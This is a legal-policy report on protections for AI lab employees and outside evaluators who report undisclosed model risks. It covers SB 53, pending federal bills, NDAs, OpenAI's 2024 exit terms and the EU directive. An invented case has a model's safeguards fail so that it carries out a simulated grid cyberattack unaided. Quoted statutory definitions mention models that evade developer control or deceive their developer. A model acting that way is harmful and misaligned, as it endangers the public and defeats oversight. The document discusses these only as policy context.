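# Legal protection for AI auditors and staff who report undisclosed model risks

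## Who learns of undisclosed model risks, and which laws might protect them

Developers of large AI models test them, usually before release, for abilities that could do serious harm, such as planning a cyberattack or helping someone make a biological weapon. They also test the safeguards that should stop the model from giving that help. Developers run many of these tests themselves and hire outside firms to run others. They then publish a safety report and largely choose what goes in it. An undisclosed model risk is a danger in an AI system, or a failure of its safeguards, that the developer knows or should know about and has not told the authorities or the public.

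Employees and outside testers are often the first to learn of an undisclosed model risk, but the law protects them only in some cases if they report it. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) points out that the United States has no general whistleblower statute. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers only government employees. Private-sector workers are protected only for reporting particular kinds of wrongdoing, and most state laws protect them only for reporting that someone broke the law. A worker who reports a frightening test result may therefore be unprotected, because the result may not involve any illegal act. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained about this gap in an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They also objected to the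 breadth of their confidentiality agreements.

Since then, California has passed a law that protects some AI staff, and the European Union has extended its whistleblower rules to breaches of its AI Act. Members of Congress have made several proposals, none of which had become law by 1 December 2026.

### An invented case

In a hypothetical case, a developer has trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, the size at which California's SB 53 starts to apply. Shortly before release, A, a staff researcher, runs a test on a simulated power grid. The model's safeguards fail, and it carries out an entire cyberattack without human help. B, an evaluator at a testing firm hired by the developer, runs a similar test and gets the same result. The developer releases the model anyway. In its safety report, it gives the cyber tests one paragraph, describes the safeguards as effective and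 omits this result.

A's employment contract has a confidentiality clause. B's firm has signed a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract that forbids revealing specified information, and B works under its terms. Nobody has been hurt, and it is unclear whether the developer has broken any law. Both A and B think at least a regulator should know.

A and B are exposed to retaliation in different ways. A's own employer may want to punish A, which is the situation legislators usually have in mind when they write whistleblower law. The company with a motive to punish B is a customer of B's employer. It does not need to fire anyone, because it can hire a different testing firm next time. B's manager can foresee this and may punish B to keep the customer.

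### What each person can see and lose

Safety staff see the most, because they design the tests for dangerous abilities, read the raw results and often advise on whether to release a model. SB 53 limits its AI-specific whistleblower protection to "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Staff who speak out can lose their salary and, at companies that pay partly in shares, equity worth much more. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, risked nearly $2 million of vested equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, though OpenAI backed down after the press reported it.

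Other staff may see only part of the evidence. A security engineer may notice odd network traffic during a test, and a lawyer who reads two drafts of a safety report may know which paragraph was cut. They stand to lose the same things as safety staff, but a statute that names only safety roles may not cover them. Seniority offers little protection either. Sayidali and colleagues recount that in January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said the dismissal had nothing to do with her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination, which she denies. Outsiders cannot tell who is right, and that uncertainty itself discourages colleagues who are wondering whether to speak.

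Contractors may do similar work without employee status. Some probe models for weaknesses, while others rate outputs or maintain systems, and what they see depends on the task. A company that dislikes a contractor's report can let the contract expire.

B is an outside evaluator, who tests a model under an agreement with its developer. The agreement sets which version of the model B's firm receives and for how long, and it need not include access to the developer's internal discussions. So B knows that the test revealed a fault and can see that the published report omits it, but may not know whether A's team found the same fault or whether the developer fixed it before release. An embedded evaluator, who works inside the developer with continuing access to its models and staff, would be better placed to find out, but the developer can withdraw that access.

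AI auditors check whether a developer meets a law or standard, so that others can rely on the result. In principle, they might see more than any evaluator. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a pending U.S. House bill on oversight of the largest models, would require a large developer to give its yearly auditor timely access to all the records, systems and staff the audit reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer publishes. The same clause would let the developer restrict note-taking and copying and require the auditor to read the material on its premises, so an auditor could see an undisclosed test result but have no copy of it. The developer would also choose and pay the auditor. The bill forbids tying the fee to the findings, but that clause does not require the developer to rehire the same firm.

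Independent researchers have no agreement with the developer beyond the ordinary terms of service. They see only the public product, so they may discover a failed safeguard without learning that the developer already knew of it. The developer cannot dismiss them, but it can close their accounts or sue them.

### Protection from punishment and protection from liability

The law can help these people in two ways. Whistleblower protection forbids punishing a person for reporting wrongdoing or danger, and gives them a remedy if it happens. A safe harbour is a rule or promise that conduct meeting stated conditions will not lead to liability or sanctions. A needs whistleblower protection because they fear dismissal, while the independent researcher, who fears a lawsuit, needs a safe harbour. B may well need both.

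The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to retain a licensed private body, called an "independent verification organization" (IVO), to assess them continuously. The IVO would be immune from lawsuits over losses from a catastrophic risk in a model it had assessed, unless an injured person could show wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. This wide safe harbour would not protect an IVO employee who is sacked for pressing an unwelcome finding.

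### Six questions

A report counts as a protected disclosure only if its content, its recipient and the person making it all meet the conditions of a whistleblower law. How much protection A or B has depends on who reports, what they report, whom they tell, which contract restricts them, what remedy they have, and whether they have a right or a duty to report.

The main Senate bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act (S. 1792), would cover current and former employees and independent contractors of AI companies, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Sayidali and colleagues instead say contractors were added in a later version of the proposal, an amendment to the annual defence bill. Even if the bill does cover contractors, it is unclear whether it would cover B, because the developer's contract is with B's firm.

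S. 1792 would protect a warning of a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security even if nobody had broken a law. A could fairly argue that the warning meets that test, because the ability the model showed was real even though the grid was simulated. SB 53 is stricter because it requires the danger to be tied to a catastrophe.

The right recipient can be hard to find. The FRONTIER Act would set up two confidential channels to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. Any member of the public could use the first to report critical safety incidents. The bill defines these as unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, loss of control, or certain kinds of deception by the model against its developer. A bad result in a test that ran as planned is probably none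 of these. The second channel is for reports of catastrophic risk, which describes A's finding much better, but only large developers could use it. The Under Secretary would have to review developers' reports but could choose whether to review reports from the public.

A statute can override a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), and a court might refuse to enforce one even where no statute does, but someone who cannot afford to go to court will treat the NDA as binding. The remedy also has to fit the loss. Reinstatement and back pay would help A, but they are of little use to B if B keeps the job while the firm loses its largest client.

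Most whistleblower laws give people a right to report but don't require them to, while audit laws sometimes impose a duty. Under the FRONTIER Act, an IVO that judged a model to pose an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. Such a duty lets an auditor tell an angry client that the law required the report, but it also means that an auditor who stays silent breaches its own obligations. B's firm, as an ordinary hired tester, would have no such duty.

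### The laws and bills in early December 2026

| Law or bill | Jurisdiction | Status | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | California | In force since 1 January 2026 | Safety frameworks, incident reports and protection for covered employees |
| AB 1405 | California | Bill from 2025; later action unconfirmed | Enrolment and conduct rules for AI auditors |
| SB 813 | California | Bill from 2025; later action unconfirmed | State recognition of private bodies that verify AI safety |
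| SB 315 | Illinois | Passed the legislature in 2026 | Safety duties for frontier developers |
| SB 5 | Connecticut | Law since 2026 | Broad regulation of AI |
| RAISE Act | New York | Law; takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Safety plans and incident reports from frontier developers |
| Whistleblower Directive, as applied to the AI Act | European Union | In force; extends to AI Act breaches from 2 August 2026 | Protection for people who report breaches of EU law |
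| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (S. 1792) | US, federal | Pending in the Senate | Protection for AI workers who report violations, dangers or security flaws |
| Senate amendment 6115 to the defence authorisation bill | US, federal | On offer since June 2026; place in the final text unclear | Nearly the same protections as S. 1792 |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | US, federal | In House committee; a sponsor is rewriting it | Transparency, audits, incident reports and emergency orders |

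### How the federal bills got here

Senator Chuck Grassley, the Iowa Republican who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, introduced S. 1792 on 15 May 2025 with support from both parties. The bill did not advance over the next year. In June 2026 Grassley and Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, offered nearly identical language as an amendment to the National Defense Authorization Act, the yearly defence policy bill. Sayidali and colleagues thought the amendment gave the proposal its best chance of a vote because Congress treats the defence bill as one it must pass.

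In the same month, two House members, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft of a separate bill, the Great American AI Act. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* lists employee whistleblower protections among the draft's main provisions, alongside transparency rules and incident reports. The sponsors later split up the draft and, on 23 July, introduced its frontier-safety core as the FRONTIER Act, without the whistleblower protections. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a July 2026 post on the Canary Institute's blog by a writer who disclaims legal training, called the omission odd because the new bill creates a channel through which an employee could report an incident but does not protect the employee's job. The omission is odder still because Legal 500 names Obernolte as a co-sponsor of the AI Whistleblower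 Protection Act, though perhaps the sponsors meant to pursue the two measures separately.

Neither bill made much progress in the autumn. In late September Grassley tried to pass S. 1792 by unanimous consent, a procedure that skips the usual debate and vote but fails if a single senator objects. The attempt evidently failed, since Legal 500 still described the bill as pending on 5 November. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that Obernolte hoped for a House committee hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and thought a combined AI package could reach the floor in December. No hearing appears to have followed. Trahan instead released a summary of a rewritten bill on 19 November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not signed on to the changes.

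That leaves the defence bill, which Congress still had to negotiate and pass when Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) appeared on 17 November. That month, lawmakers were circulating new language on chip exports to add to the bill. The final text was not settled, so it was unclear whether it would include the Grassley–Coons amendment.

Time is short because bills that have not become law lapse when a Congress ends, and the next Congress convenes on 3 January 2027, as Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) notes. S. 1792 and the FRONTIER Act would lapse then, as would the amendment unless it had become law as part of the defence bill. Sponsors can reintroduce the same text, but it gets a new number and goes back to committee. The committees will also have new leaders, because Democrats won both chambers in the November elections. Grassley will lose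 his chairmanship, which need not hurt a proposal with Democratic co-sponsors, but someone else will decide when the committee takes it up.

### What federal pre-emption could do to the state laws

Pre-emption means that federal law displaces state law. The June draft would have suspended state laws on the development of AI models for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, is narrower. It would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, third-party auditing and verification, and incident reporting. *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026), from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples of the statutes it targets. The Act would leave in place generally applicable laws,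 rules for those who deploy or use AI, and laws that protect minors.

SB 53's whistleblower clause might survive even this version, because a ban on retaliation is not obviously a rule about transparency, audits or incident reports. But the sponsor's summary names SB 53 without exempting any part of it. SB 53 also lets covered employees report breaches of its own duties, among other things, and if federal law cancelled those duties, A would have no such breaches to report. The FRONTIER Act would fill some of the gap, since it forbids a developer to knowingly convey a false impression in its transparency report. A state law that protects reports of illegal conduct in general might then protect A for reporting a violation of that rule.

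The federal replacement might also arrive late, because the bill would give large developers at least a year after enactment before the framework and audit duties fell due. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute otherwise welcomed the bill but asked Congress, in a statement carried by Capitol Releases, not to displace state laws until their federal replacements were ready. The Canary Institute warns in a post that a court could strike down the federal duties and leave the pre-emption in force, because nothing in the bill ties the two together.

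Trahan's rewrite would remove most of this problem. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (29 November 2026) reported that the rewrite turns the clause into "floor preemption", under which state laws more protective than the federal one would survive. She had not yet released the full text. If the final version still contained no whistleblower section, a state law that had one would seem more protective on that point. But someone would have to decide whether to compare the laws clause by clause or as a whole.

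The executive branch has meanwhile tried to limit state AI laws without a statute. An executive order of December 2025 created a Justice Department task force to challenge them in court, and in July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a policy statement that would treat some of them as impliedly pre-empted. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, disputes that the commission has that power, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). Political pressure has worked faster than litigation. A Utah bill to give AI whistleblowers a right to sue, HB 286, cleared a House committee without dissent. The White House then told the state senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which died in the Senate, as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*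 (2026) reports.

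## Confidentiality and non-disparagement clauses, and the laws that override them

When they started work, A and B each signed an NDA and a non-disparagement clause, which forbids criticising a company, even with public or true information. The NDA stops A from describing the failed test. The non-disparagement clause would also stop A from calling the published safety report misleading, even if A relied only on the report itself.

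Several laws override confidentiality and non-disparagement clauses for some purposes. Most were not written with AI in mind, and each removes only part of a contract. The contracts OpenAI used until 2024 are a useful first example because the full text of one became public.

### What OpenAI asked leavers to sign

OpenAI pays its staff partly in units, a form of equity that employees earn, or "vest", by staying at the company. In a standard exit letter, OpenAI (2024) told people who resigned that they had to sign a release of claims within 60 days to keep their vested units.

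In the release, departing staff settled claims and promised, with no end date, not to make disparaging statements calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation. They also promised to keep its terms secret from everyone except their lawyer, tax adviser, accountant and immediate family, and they were liable if any of those people disclosed the terms. If someone who had signed broke either promise, OpenAI could take back the equity and recover its legal costs. Any dispute would go to private arbitration, and the loser would normally pay the winner's legal fees.

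The release did allow departing staff to give information to any state or federal agency, but they had to give up any money an agency might recover on their behalf. This exception applied only to the release, and the confidentiality agreement they had signed on joining stayed in force. Unless that agreement had a similar exception, a cautious employee could not be sure that talking to an agency was safe.

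Because the terms were secret, outsiders did not know that former staff had promised not to criticise the company, and could easily mistake their silence for approval. Outsiders learned of the promise after Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign, which put his equity of nearly $2 million at risk. In a thread that simeon_c started on the forum LessWrong, Kokotajlo estimated that the equity made up at least 85% of his family's net worth, and said he had wanted to stay free to criticise the company. He still had to honour the confidentiality agreement from when he joined.

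Vox reported the terms in May 2024, and OpenAI backed down within a week. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised and wrote that he had not known about the threat to equity, in a statement reproduced in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. Gizmodo then reported that senior executives, including Altman, had signed documents containing such terms, according to papers leaked to Vox. On 23 May the company told former staff that it had never cancelled vested units and never would, whether or not they had signed. It also promised to drop the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and to release former staff from it. NBC Los Angeles reported an exception for people whose clause was mutual, meaning that OpenAI had also promised not to disparage them. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024)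 reported that the release covered a majority of past employees.

It is unclear how far former staff could rely on the memo. Mowshowitz (2024), in *OpenAI Fallout*, doubted that it was legally binding, because former staff gave nothing in exchange for it and nobody signed a new agreement. Courts sometimes enforce a one-sided promise that people have reasonably relied on, so his doubt may be too strong. His other objection is harder to answer. OpenAI's shares were not publicly traded, so staff could usually sell only in sales that the company organised, and the memo did not promise to let critics take part. OpenAI could therefore still punish critics by excluding them from these sales, without cancelling any of their units.

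### The complaint to the SEC

In July 2024 one or more anonymous whistleblowers challenged OpenAI's contracts before the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US agency that polices what companies tell investors. Their lawyers set out four alleged violations in Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024):

- The non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reports of securities violations to the SEC.
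- Staff needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities.
- Staff had to keep secret agreements that themselves broke securities law.
- Staff had to give up the payments that Congress created to reward whistleblowers.

The lawyers asked the SEC to inspect every OpenAI contract that contained an NDA, fine the company for each improper one and make it tell past and current staff about their right to report.

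The exit release supports the fourth allegation fairly well. It supports the second less well because it makes an exception for agencies, although that allegation may refer to the joining agreement or other contracts. In a letter to Altman on 1 August, Grassley (2024) asked whether OpenAI had removed the restrictive terms, how many employees had sought permission to speak to federal authorities since 2023, and how often the company had granted it. Those figures would have shown whether the consent rule stopped anyone from speaking to the authorities in practice. The SEC does not normally confirm investigations, so the complaint remains an allegation.

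### SEC Rule 21F-17

The whistleblowers relied on Rule 21F-17, which the SEC adopted in 2011. The rule prohibits any action to impede an individual from communicating directly with SEC staff about a possible securities violation, including enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement against such a communication.

The SEC can fine a company for the wording of a contract alone. The first such case, in 2015, was against the engineering firm KBR, which had made witnesses in internal investigations sign a warning that they could lose their jobs if they discussed the matter with outsiders without the legal department's approval. KBR paid $130,000, although the SEC knew of no one whom the warning had stopped from reporting to it.

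Two cases from September 2023 are closer to OpenAI's contracts. The investment firm D. E. Shaw paid $10 million, partly because it had withheld deferred pay from departing employees until they declared that they had filed no complaint with any government agency. Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, paid $225,000 for separation agreements that let departing employees report to the SEC but made them give up any whistleblower award. Monolith's case matters for AI developers because it shows that the rule applies to private companies too, though the penalty was small compared with Kokotajlo's equity, which alone was worth about nine times as much.

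The rule covers B as well as A because it binds any "person" and protects any "individual". But it helps them only if the developer may have broken securities law. A developer that tells investors its safeguards work, while holding a test result that shows otherwise, may have done so by misleading them about something that affects the company's value. The rule overrides the NDA only for disclosures to the SEC, and A and B would depend on the SEC to enforce the rule.

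### The trade-secret immunity

A trade secret is information that is valuable because a company has taken care to keep it secret, which could easily describe an unpublished test result. Anyone who discloses one without permission risks a lawsuit and, in some cases, prosecution. In 2016 Congress created an exception, now in section 1833(b) of Title 18 of the US Code. An individual is immune from liability under federal and state trade-secret law if the disclosure meets these conditions:

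1. The person discloses the secret in confidence.
2. The recipient is a federal, state or local government official, or a lawyer.
3. The person's sole purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law.

The immunity also covers a secret disclosed in a court filing if the filing is under seal, meaning the court keeps it from the public.

Employers must mention the immunity in any contract that covers trade secrets with an employee, contractor or consultant. An employer that omits the notice can still sue that person, but cannot recover punitive damages or lawyers' fees from them. The immunity protects individuals, whatever their job title and whether or not their contract includes the notice. B therefore has it, but B's firm probably does not.

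The third condition matters most for AI because it excludes dangers that break no law, however serious. Disclosures in the invented case may still qualify, because SB 53 forbids frontier developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The developer called its safeguards effective and left out a test in which they failed, so A and B could both suspect a violation. The immunity covers suspected violations, so they do not have to be right. They would have had less reason to suspect a violation if the developer had published nothing about cyber risk.

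The immunity also has a gap, because it protects people from claims under trade-secret law, while a claim that A broke an NDA falls under contract law. A judge might well think it absurd to allow a contract claim over a disclosure that Congress shielded from trade-secret claims, but the statute does not settle the point.

### The nuclear rule

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses US nuclear plants, has a wider rule. It adopted the rule in 1990 after learning that some settlements of workers' complaints restricted what the workers could tell it. Under 10 CFR 50.7(f), no agreement affecting the terms of someone's employment may "prohibit, restrict, or otherwise discourage" that person from giving the NRC or the employer information about safety matters. The rule applies to settlements as well as employment contracts and binds licence holders, licence applicants, and their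 contractors and subcontractors.

This rule would suit A and B better than either of the previous two. It covers potential violations and any other matter within the NRC's responsibilities, so a worker can report a hazard without identifying a law that someone broke. Because it uses the word "discourage", a rule worded like this one could also prohibit contracts that allow reports but make them costly, such as OpenAI's, under which leavers gave up any money an agency recovered for them. A company that breaks the NRC's rule can be fined or lose its licence.

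AI developers face no equivalent of the nuclear power rule, because no US agency licenses frontier models. Congress could copy the rule's wording, but it would have to choose a different penalty and an agency to enforce it. Even the nuclear rule still allows confidentiality agreements to bar disclosures to the press.

### SB 53 and the Senate bill

SB 53 overrides gagging contracts specifically for AI staff. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* explains that a developer may not adopt or enforce any policy or contract that prevents covered employees from disclosing a catastrophic risk or a violation of the law. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that the information reveals such a risk or violation. Employees may report to California's attorney general, federal authorities, managers with authority over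 them, and colleagues with power to investigate. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue for damages, an injunction and lawyers' fees.

A is a covered employee because A's job is to assess these risks, so the developer could not use the NDA to stop A from telling the attorney general about the simulated attack, as long as A reasonably believed it revealed a catastrophic risk or a breach of SB 53. This clause probably does not protect B, who works for someone else. The law firm Greenberg Traurig advises developers to check that their contracts with outside firms comply with the law, but that advice gives B no rights.

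The wording is weaker than the nuclear rule's in one way, because it bans contracts that "prevent" disclosure, and a clause that only penalizes disclosure may not count as preventing it. The separate ban on retaliation might apply once the company enforced such a clause, but by then the clause might already have deterred the employee from disclosing anything.

By contrast, the main Senate bill, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S. 1792), would prevent any contract, policy or condition of employment from waiving or altering the rights it creates. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors from punishment for lawful reports to a regulator, a law-enforcement agency, a member of Congress or their own employer. The ban on retaliation would extend to "post-employment" terms, which a court could read to forbid a company from taking back a former employee's equity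 because they had reported something to Congress.

However, the bill would not ban gag clauses themselves. A developer could keep one in its contracts and face no penalty unless it retaliated against someone. The SEC's rule is stronger on this point, because most employees who read a gag clause stay quiet and never challenge it.

### Forced arbitration

In arbitration, a private decision-maker rather than a court hears the dispute. Many employers make staff agree to it in advance. It can be quicker and cheaper than a lawsuit, but there is no jury, the hearing is private, and later employees don't learn from the result. OpenAI's release also required each side to pay half the arbitrator's costs.

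The Senate bill would stop employers from forcing retaliation claims brought under it into arbitration. An employee would complain to the Secretary of Labor and, if there was no final decision within 180 days, could sue in federal court and ask for a jury. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which protects people who report fraud at publicly traded companies, already makes such arbitration agreements unenforceable for its own retaliation claims. But the Senate bill protects only the rights it creates, so if A's developer sued A for breaking the NDA, the bill would not clearly keep that dispute out of arbitration.

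California cannot easily do the same. The Federal Arbitration Act requires courts to enforce most arbitration agreements, and it overrides state laws that single them out. In 2023, a federal appeals court held that the Act overrides a California law that barred employers from making people sign such agreements to get a job. So A might have a good claim under SB 53 and still have to bring it in private arbitration.

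### The EU Whistleblower Directive

The EU's directive comes closest to a complete override. Under Article 21, people who report as the directive requires do not breach any restriction on disclosing information and incur no liability for the report, provided they had reasonable grounds to believe that the disclosure was necessary to reveal a breach of EU law. The article names trade secrets, defamation, copyright and data protection among the claims it blocks, so a company cannot avoid it by suing on different grounds. Article 24 forbids any agreement that waives or limits these rights, including an agreement to arbitrate.

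The directive also protects some disclosures to the public, which none of the American rules above does. A person may go public after reporting to an authority that took no appropriate action in time. They may also go public without reporting first if they reasonably believe there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, or that reporting to the authority would bring retaliation or be pointless.

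The directive's weak point is that it covers only breaches of listed areas of EU law, which have included the AI Act since August 2026. An employee who reports a danger that the AI Act does not regulate gets no protection from the directive, though a member state may have extended protection further. The directive also works through national laws, so employees in Dublin and Paris need to check their own country's version.

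### When courts refuse to enforce a contract

Even where no statute applies, an American court can refuse to enforce a promise if the public interest clearly outweighs the reasons for enforcing it. A 1972 oil case, *Lachman v. Sperry-Sun*, closely resembles B's situation. The owners of an oil well had hired Sperry-Sun, a surveying company, to measure the path of the well and keep the result confidential. The survey showed that the well slanted under a neighbour's land. Sperry-Sun told the neighbour, and the owners sued it for breach of contract. A federal appeals court rejected the claim because enforcing the promise would have helped the owners conceal what looked like theft.

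B could argue that a hired model tester is in the same position as a hired surveyor. The developer would answer that the surveyor had found evidence of a crime, while B has found a dangerous ability in a simulation, and that Sperry-Sun told the victim, while B's potential victims are the public. I expect a judge would be sympathetic if B told a regulator and much less so if B told a newspaper, but B cannot know before speaking. A statute is more useful than a doctrine like this one because people need to know whether they are protected before they decide to risk their careers.

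### Public criticism and copied documents

Nearly all these American rules protect only reports to an authority and leave the non-disparagement clause in force for everything else. Someone bound by such a clause may be free to tell California's attorney general that a company's safety report is misleading, but could still break the contract by posting the same statement online. Federal labour law protects some public criticism because it lets non-managerial staff act together over their own pay and working conditions, and OpenAI's release made an exception for that right. But a warning about danger to the public is not usually a dispute about working conditions.

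The rules also give little protection to people who take documents. The trade-secret immunity does not excuse unlawful access to material, and S. 1792 would protect only a "lawful act". In *Cafasso v. General Dynamics* (2011), an employee who suspected fraud against the government had copied nearly 11 gigabytes of her employer's files. A federal appeals court saw some merit in letting whistleblowers keep relevant documents, but held her liable because she had taken far more than she could need for her claim. In *Unum v. Loftus* (2016), an employee took boxes of files from his office and gave them to his lawyer. He invoked the trade-secret immunity, but the court refused to dismiss the case before it knew what the files contained and how he meant to use them.

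The EU's rule is clearer. A person is not liable for how they obtained the information unless obtaining it was a crime in its own right. In the United States, rather than downloading the whole test archive, A would be safer describing the test from memory and telling the regulator which records to demand. But the developer could then deny A's account until someone with legal powers sees the records.

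### The case for secrecy

Developers have good reasons to want confidentiality. A competitor could copy training methods or test designs that cost millions to develop. An account of how a model got past its safeguards might help an attacker bypass them. Staff who expect their drafts to appear in the press may stop writing down their doubts, and the company would then know less about its own models.

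People who worry about AI risk often accept NDAs. One participant in the LessWrong thread had signed at least three with OpenAI, including one to attend an event and one to give a talk, and thought them entirely reasonable, but objected much more to non-disparagement agreements. Another replied that NDAs vary a lot in scope, and guessed that those for contractors and events are much less limiting than those for full-time staff. They added that signers tend to avoid the legal uncertainty by sharing almost nothing about the company. These are only the impressions of a few forum users, but if signers do react this way, an NDA can deter them from discussing far more than it covers.

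Most arguments for secrecy do not apply to a confidential report, because a regulator can read a test result without publishing it. The trade-secret immunity covers only disclosures made in confidence. Agencies do leak, get hacked and receive requests for public records, but these are reasons to make them handle the material securely rather than withholding it from them. Companies in many other industries already give regulators confidential information.

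These reasons also do little to justify a non-disparagement clause. An NDA already protects trade secrets and security details, so a non-disparagement clause only adds a ban on criticism that reveals neither. The best argument for one is that two parties who have fallen out may both want to end a public quarrel. That argument fits a negotiated, mutual settlement, but not a standard form that every departing employee must sign to keep their own equity. Still, a lawyer who drafts such contracts told Mowshowitz that people who receive equity should expect to sign a non-disparagement clause, though the lawyer thought it unacceptable to give departing employees only a week to sign, as OpenAI had sometimes done.

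### What A and B may say, and to whom

Suppose that A and B both work in California, that neither contract has an exception for whistleblowers, and that both reasonably believe the safety report broke SB 53's rule against misleading statements. The table shows each person's legal position under the law in force in December 2026.

| Recipient | A, the staff researcher | B, the outside evaluator |
|---|---|---|
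| Regulator | May tell the state attorney general or a federal authority about the danger or the violation. May tell the SEC about a possible securities violation. | May tell the SEC about a possible securities violation. With other agencies, has immunity from trade-secret claims but could still face a claim under the NDA. |
| Lawyer | May disclose trade secrets in confidence in order to report the suspected violation. | Same as A. |
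| Legislator | Probably has immunity from trade-secret claims for a confidential report of the violation. It is unclear whether SB 53's "federal authority" includes a member of Congress. | Probably has the same immunity. The NDA may still apply. |
| Journalist | May not reveal the test result or criticise the company. | Same as A. |

If the developer had broken no law, B's column would be nearly empty. The trade-secret immunity would not apply, and B would have to hope that a court refused to enforce the NDA. A could still tell the attorney general or a federal authority if the danger was catastrophic enough to be covered by SB 53. Both could probably still ask a lawyer for advice, since a court is unlikely to punish someone for asking what their contract means, but they would be wise to leave out technical details.

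S. 1792 would change the legislator row most. A could tell any member of Congress about a substantial and specific danger, whether or not anyone had broken a law, and no contract could take that right away. B would have the same right against the testing firm, which counts as B's employer under the bill because it pays B. The developer does not pay B directly, so the bill might not stop the developer from suing B under the NDA. The journalist row would stay the same, because the bill does not list the press as a permitted recipient. If A and B worked in the EU, they could report a breach of the AI Act to a journalist, but only after an authority had failed to act or in one of the urgent cases the directive allows.

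The protections above mostly cover individuals, and B's firm signed its own NDA with the developer. If B reports the result, the developer may be unable to recover anything from B but still able to sue the firm for failing to keep its staff quiet. This risk gives the firm a reason to tell B to say nothing.

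## Which dangers can be reported when no law has been broken

Removing the NDA does not help A if no whistleblower law covers the warning. California's general whistleblower law, Section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, applies in every industry, but it protects employees only when they have reasonable cause to believe they are revealing a violation of law. No US statute specifically forbids companies from training or releasing a model that can attack a power grid.

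An expert group convened by Governor Gavin Newsom noticed this gap in 2025. A company could release a model in breach of its own safety policy, and clearly put people at risk, without doing anything illegal. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an official analysis of the bill, the group suggested that legislators consider protecting a wider range of reports. The bill does this in two ways. It protects warnings about danger even when no law has been broken, and it creates safety duties, so that anyone who reports a breach of them is reporting illegal conduct.

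### How a transparency law can make an omission illegal

*California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) puts the heaviest duties on "large" frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. They must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. When they release a new model, they must also publish summaries of the risk assessments made under the framework and their results. The law bans all frontier developers, including smaller ones, from making "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it.

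Employees can report a breach of any of these duties as a violation of the law. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* lists misleading statements, incomplete transparency reports, departures from the framework and failures to report incidents to the state on time. Before SB 53, these were usually bad practice but not illegal.

In the invented case, if the developer is large and its framework required A's test, it had to summarise the result and probably broke the law by leaving it out, even if every sentence it published was true. If A ran the test on their own initiative, that duty might not apply, and A would instead base the report on the developer's statement that the safeguards were effective. The developer could reply that it made the statement in good faith and on reasonable grounds, perhaps because its engineers had found a bug in the test. That would be a defence for the developer,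 but A would still be protected unless A knew about the bug. The developer could not easily call the missing result a redaction. SB 53 allows redactions to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity and public safety, but the developer must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it safely can.

This route is limited because developers write their own frameworks, and a vague promise is hard to break. The duty to publish results also applies only when a developer releases a new or substantially modified model. Ganz and Koch point out in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* that a developer that later discovers a new risk need not update its assessment or act on the risk before harm occurs. If A had first run the test a month after release, the developer might have broken no law by saying nothing. A would then need a law that protects warnings about danger.

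### What counts as a catastrophic risk in SB 53

SB 53 protects a covered employee who has reasonable cause to believe that the developer is creating a "specific and substantial danger" to the public through a catastrophic risk. The definition of that last term, in Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107*, has five parts:

1. The risk is "foreseeable and material".
2. The developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a foundation model (a general-purpose model trained on broad data) would materially contribute to the harm.
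3. More than 50 people would be killed or seriously injured, or property losses would exceed $1 billion.
4. The harm arises from a single incident.
5. In that incident, the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evades the control of its developer or user, or acts without meaningful human oversight to commit a cyberattack or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

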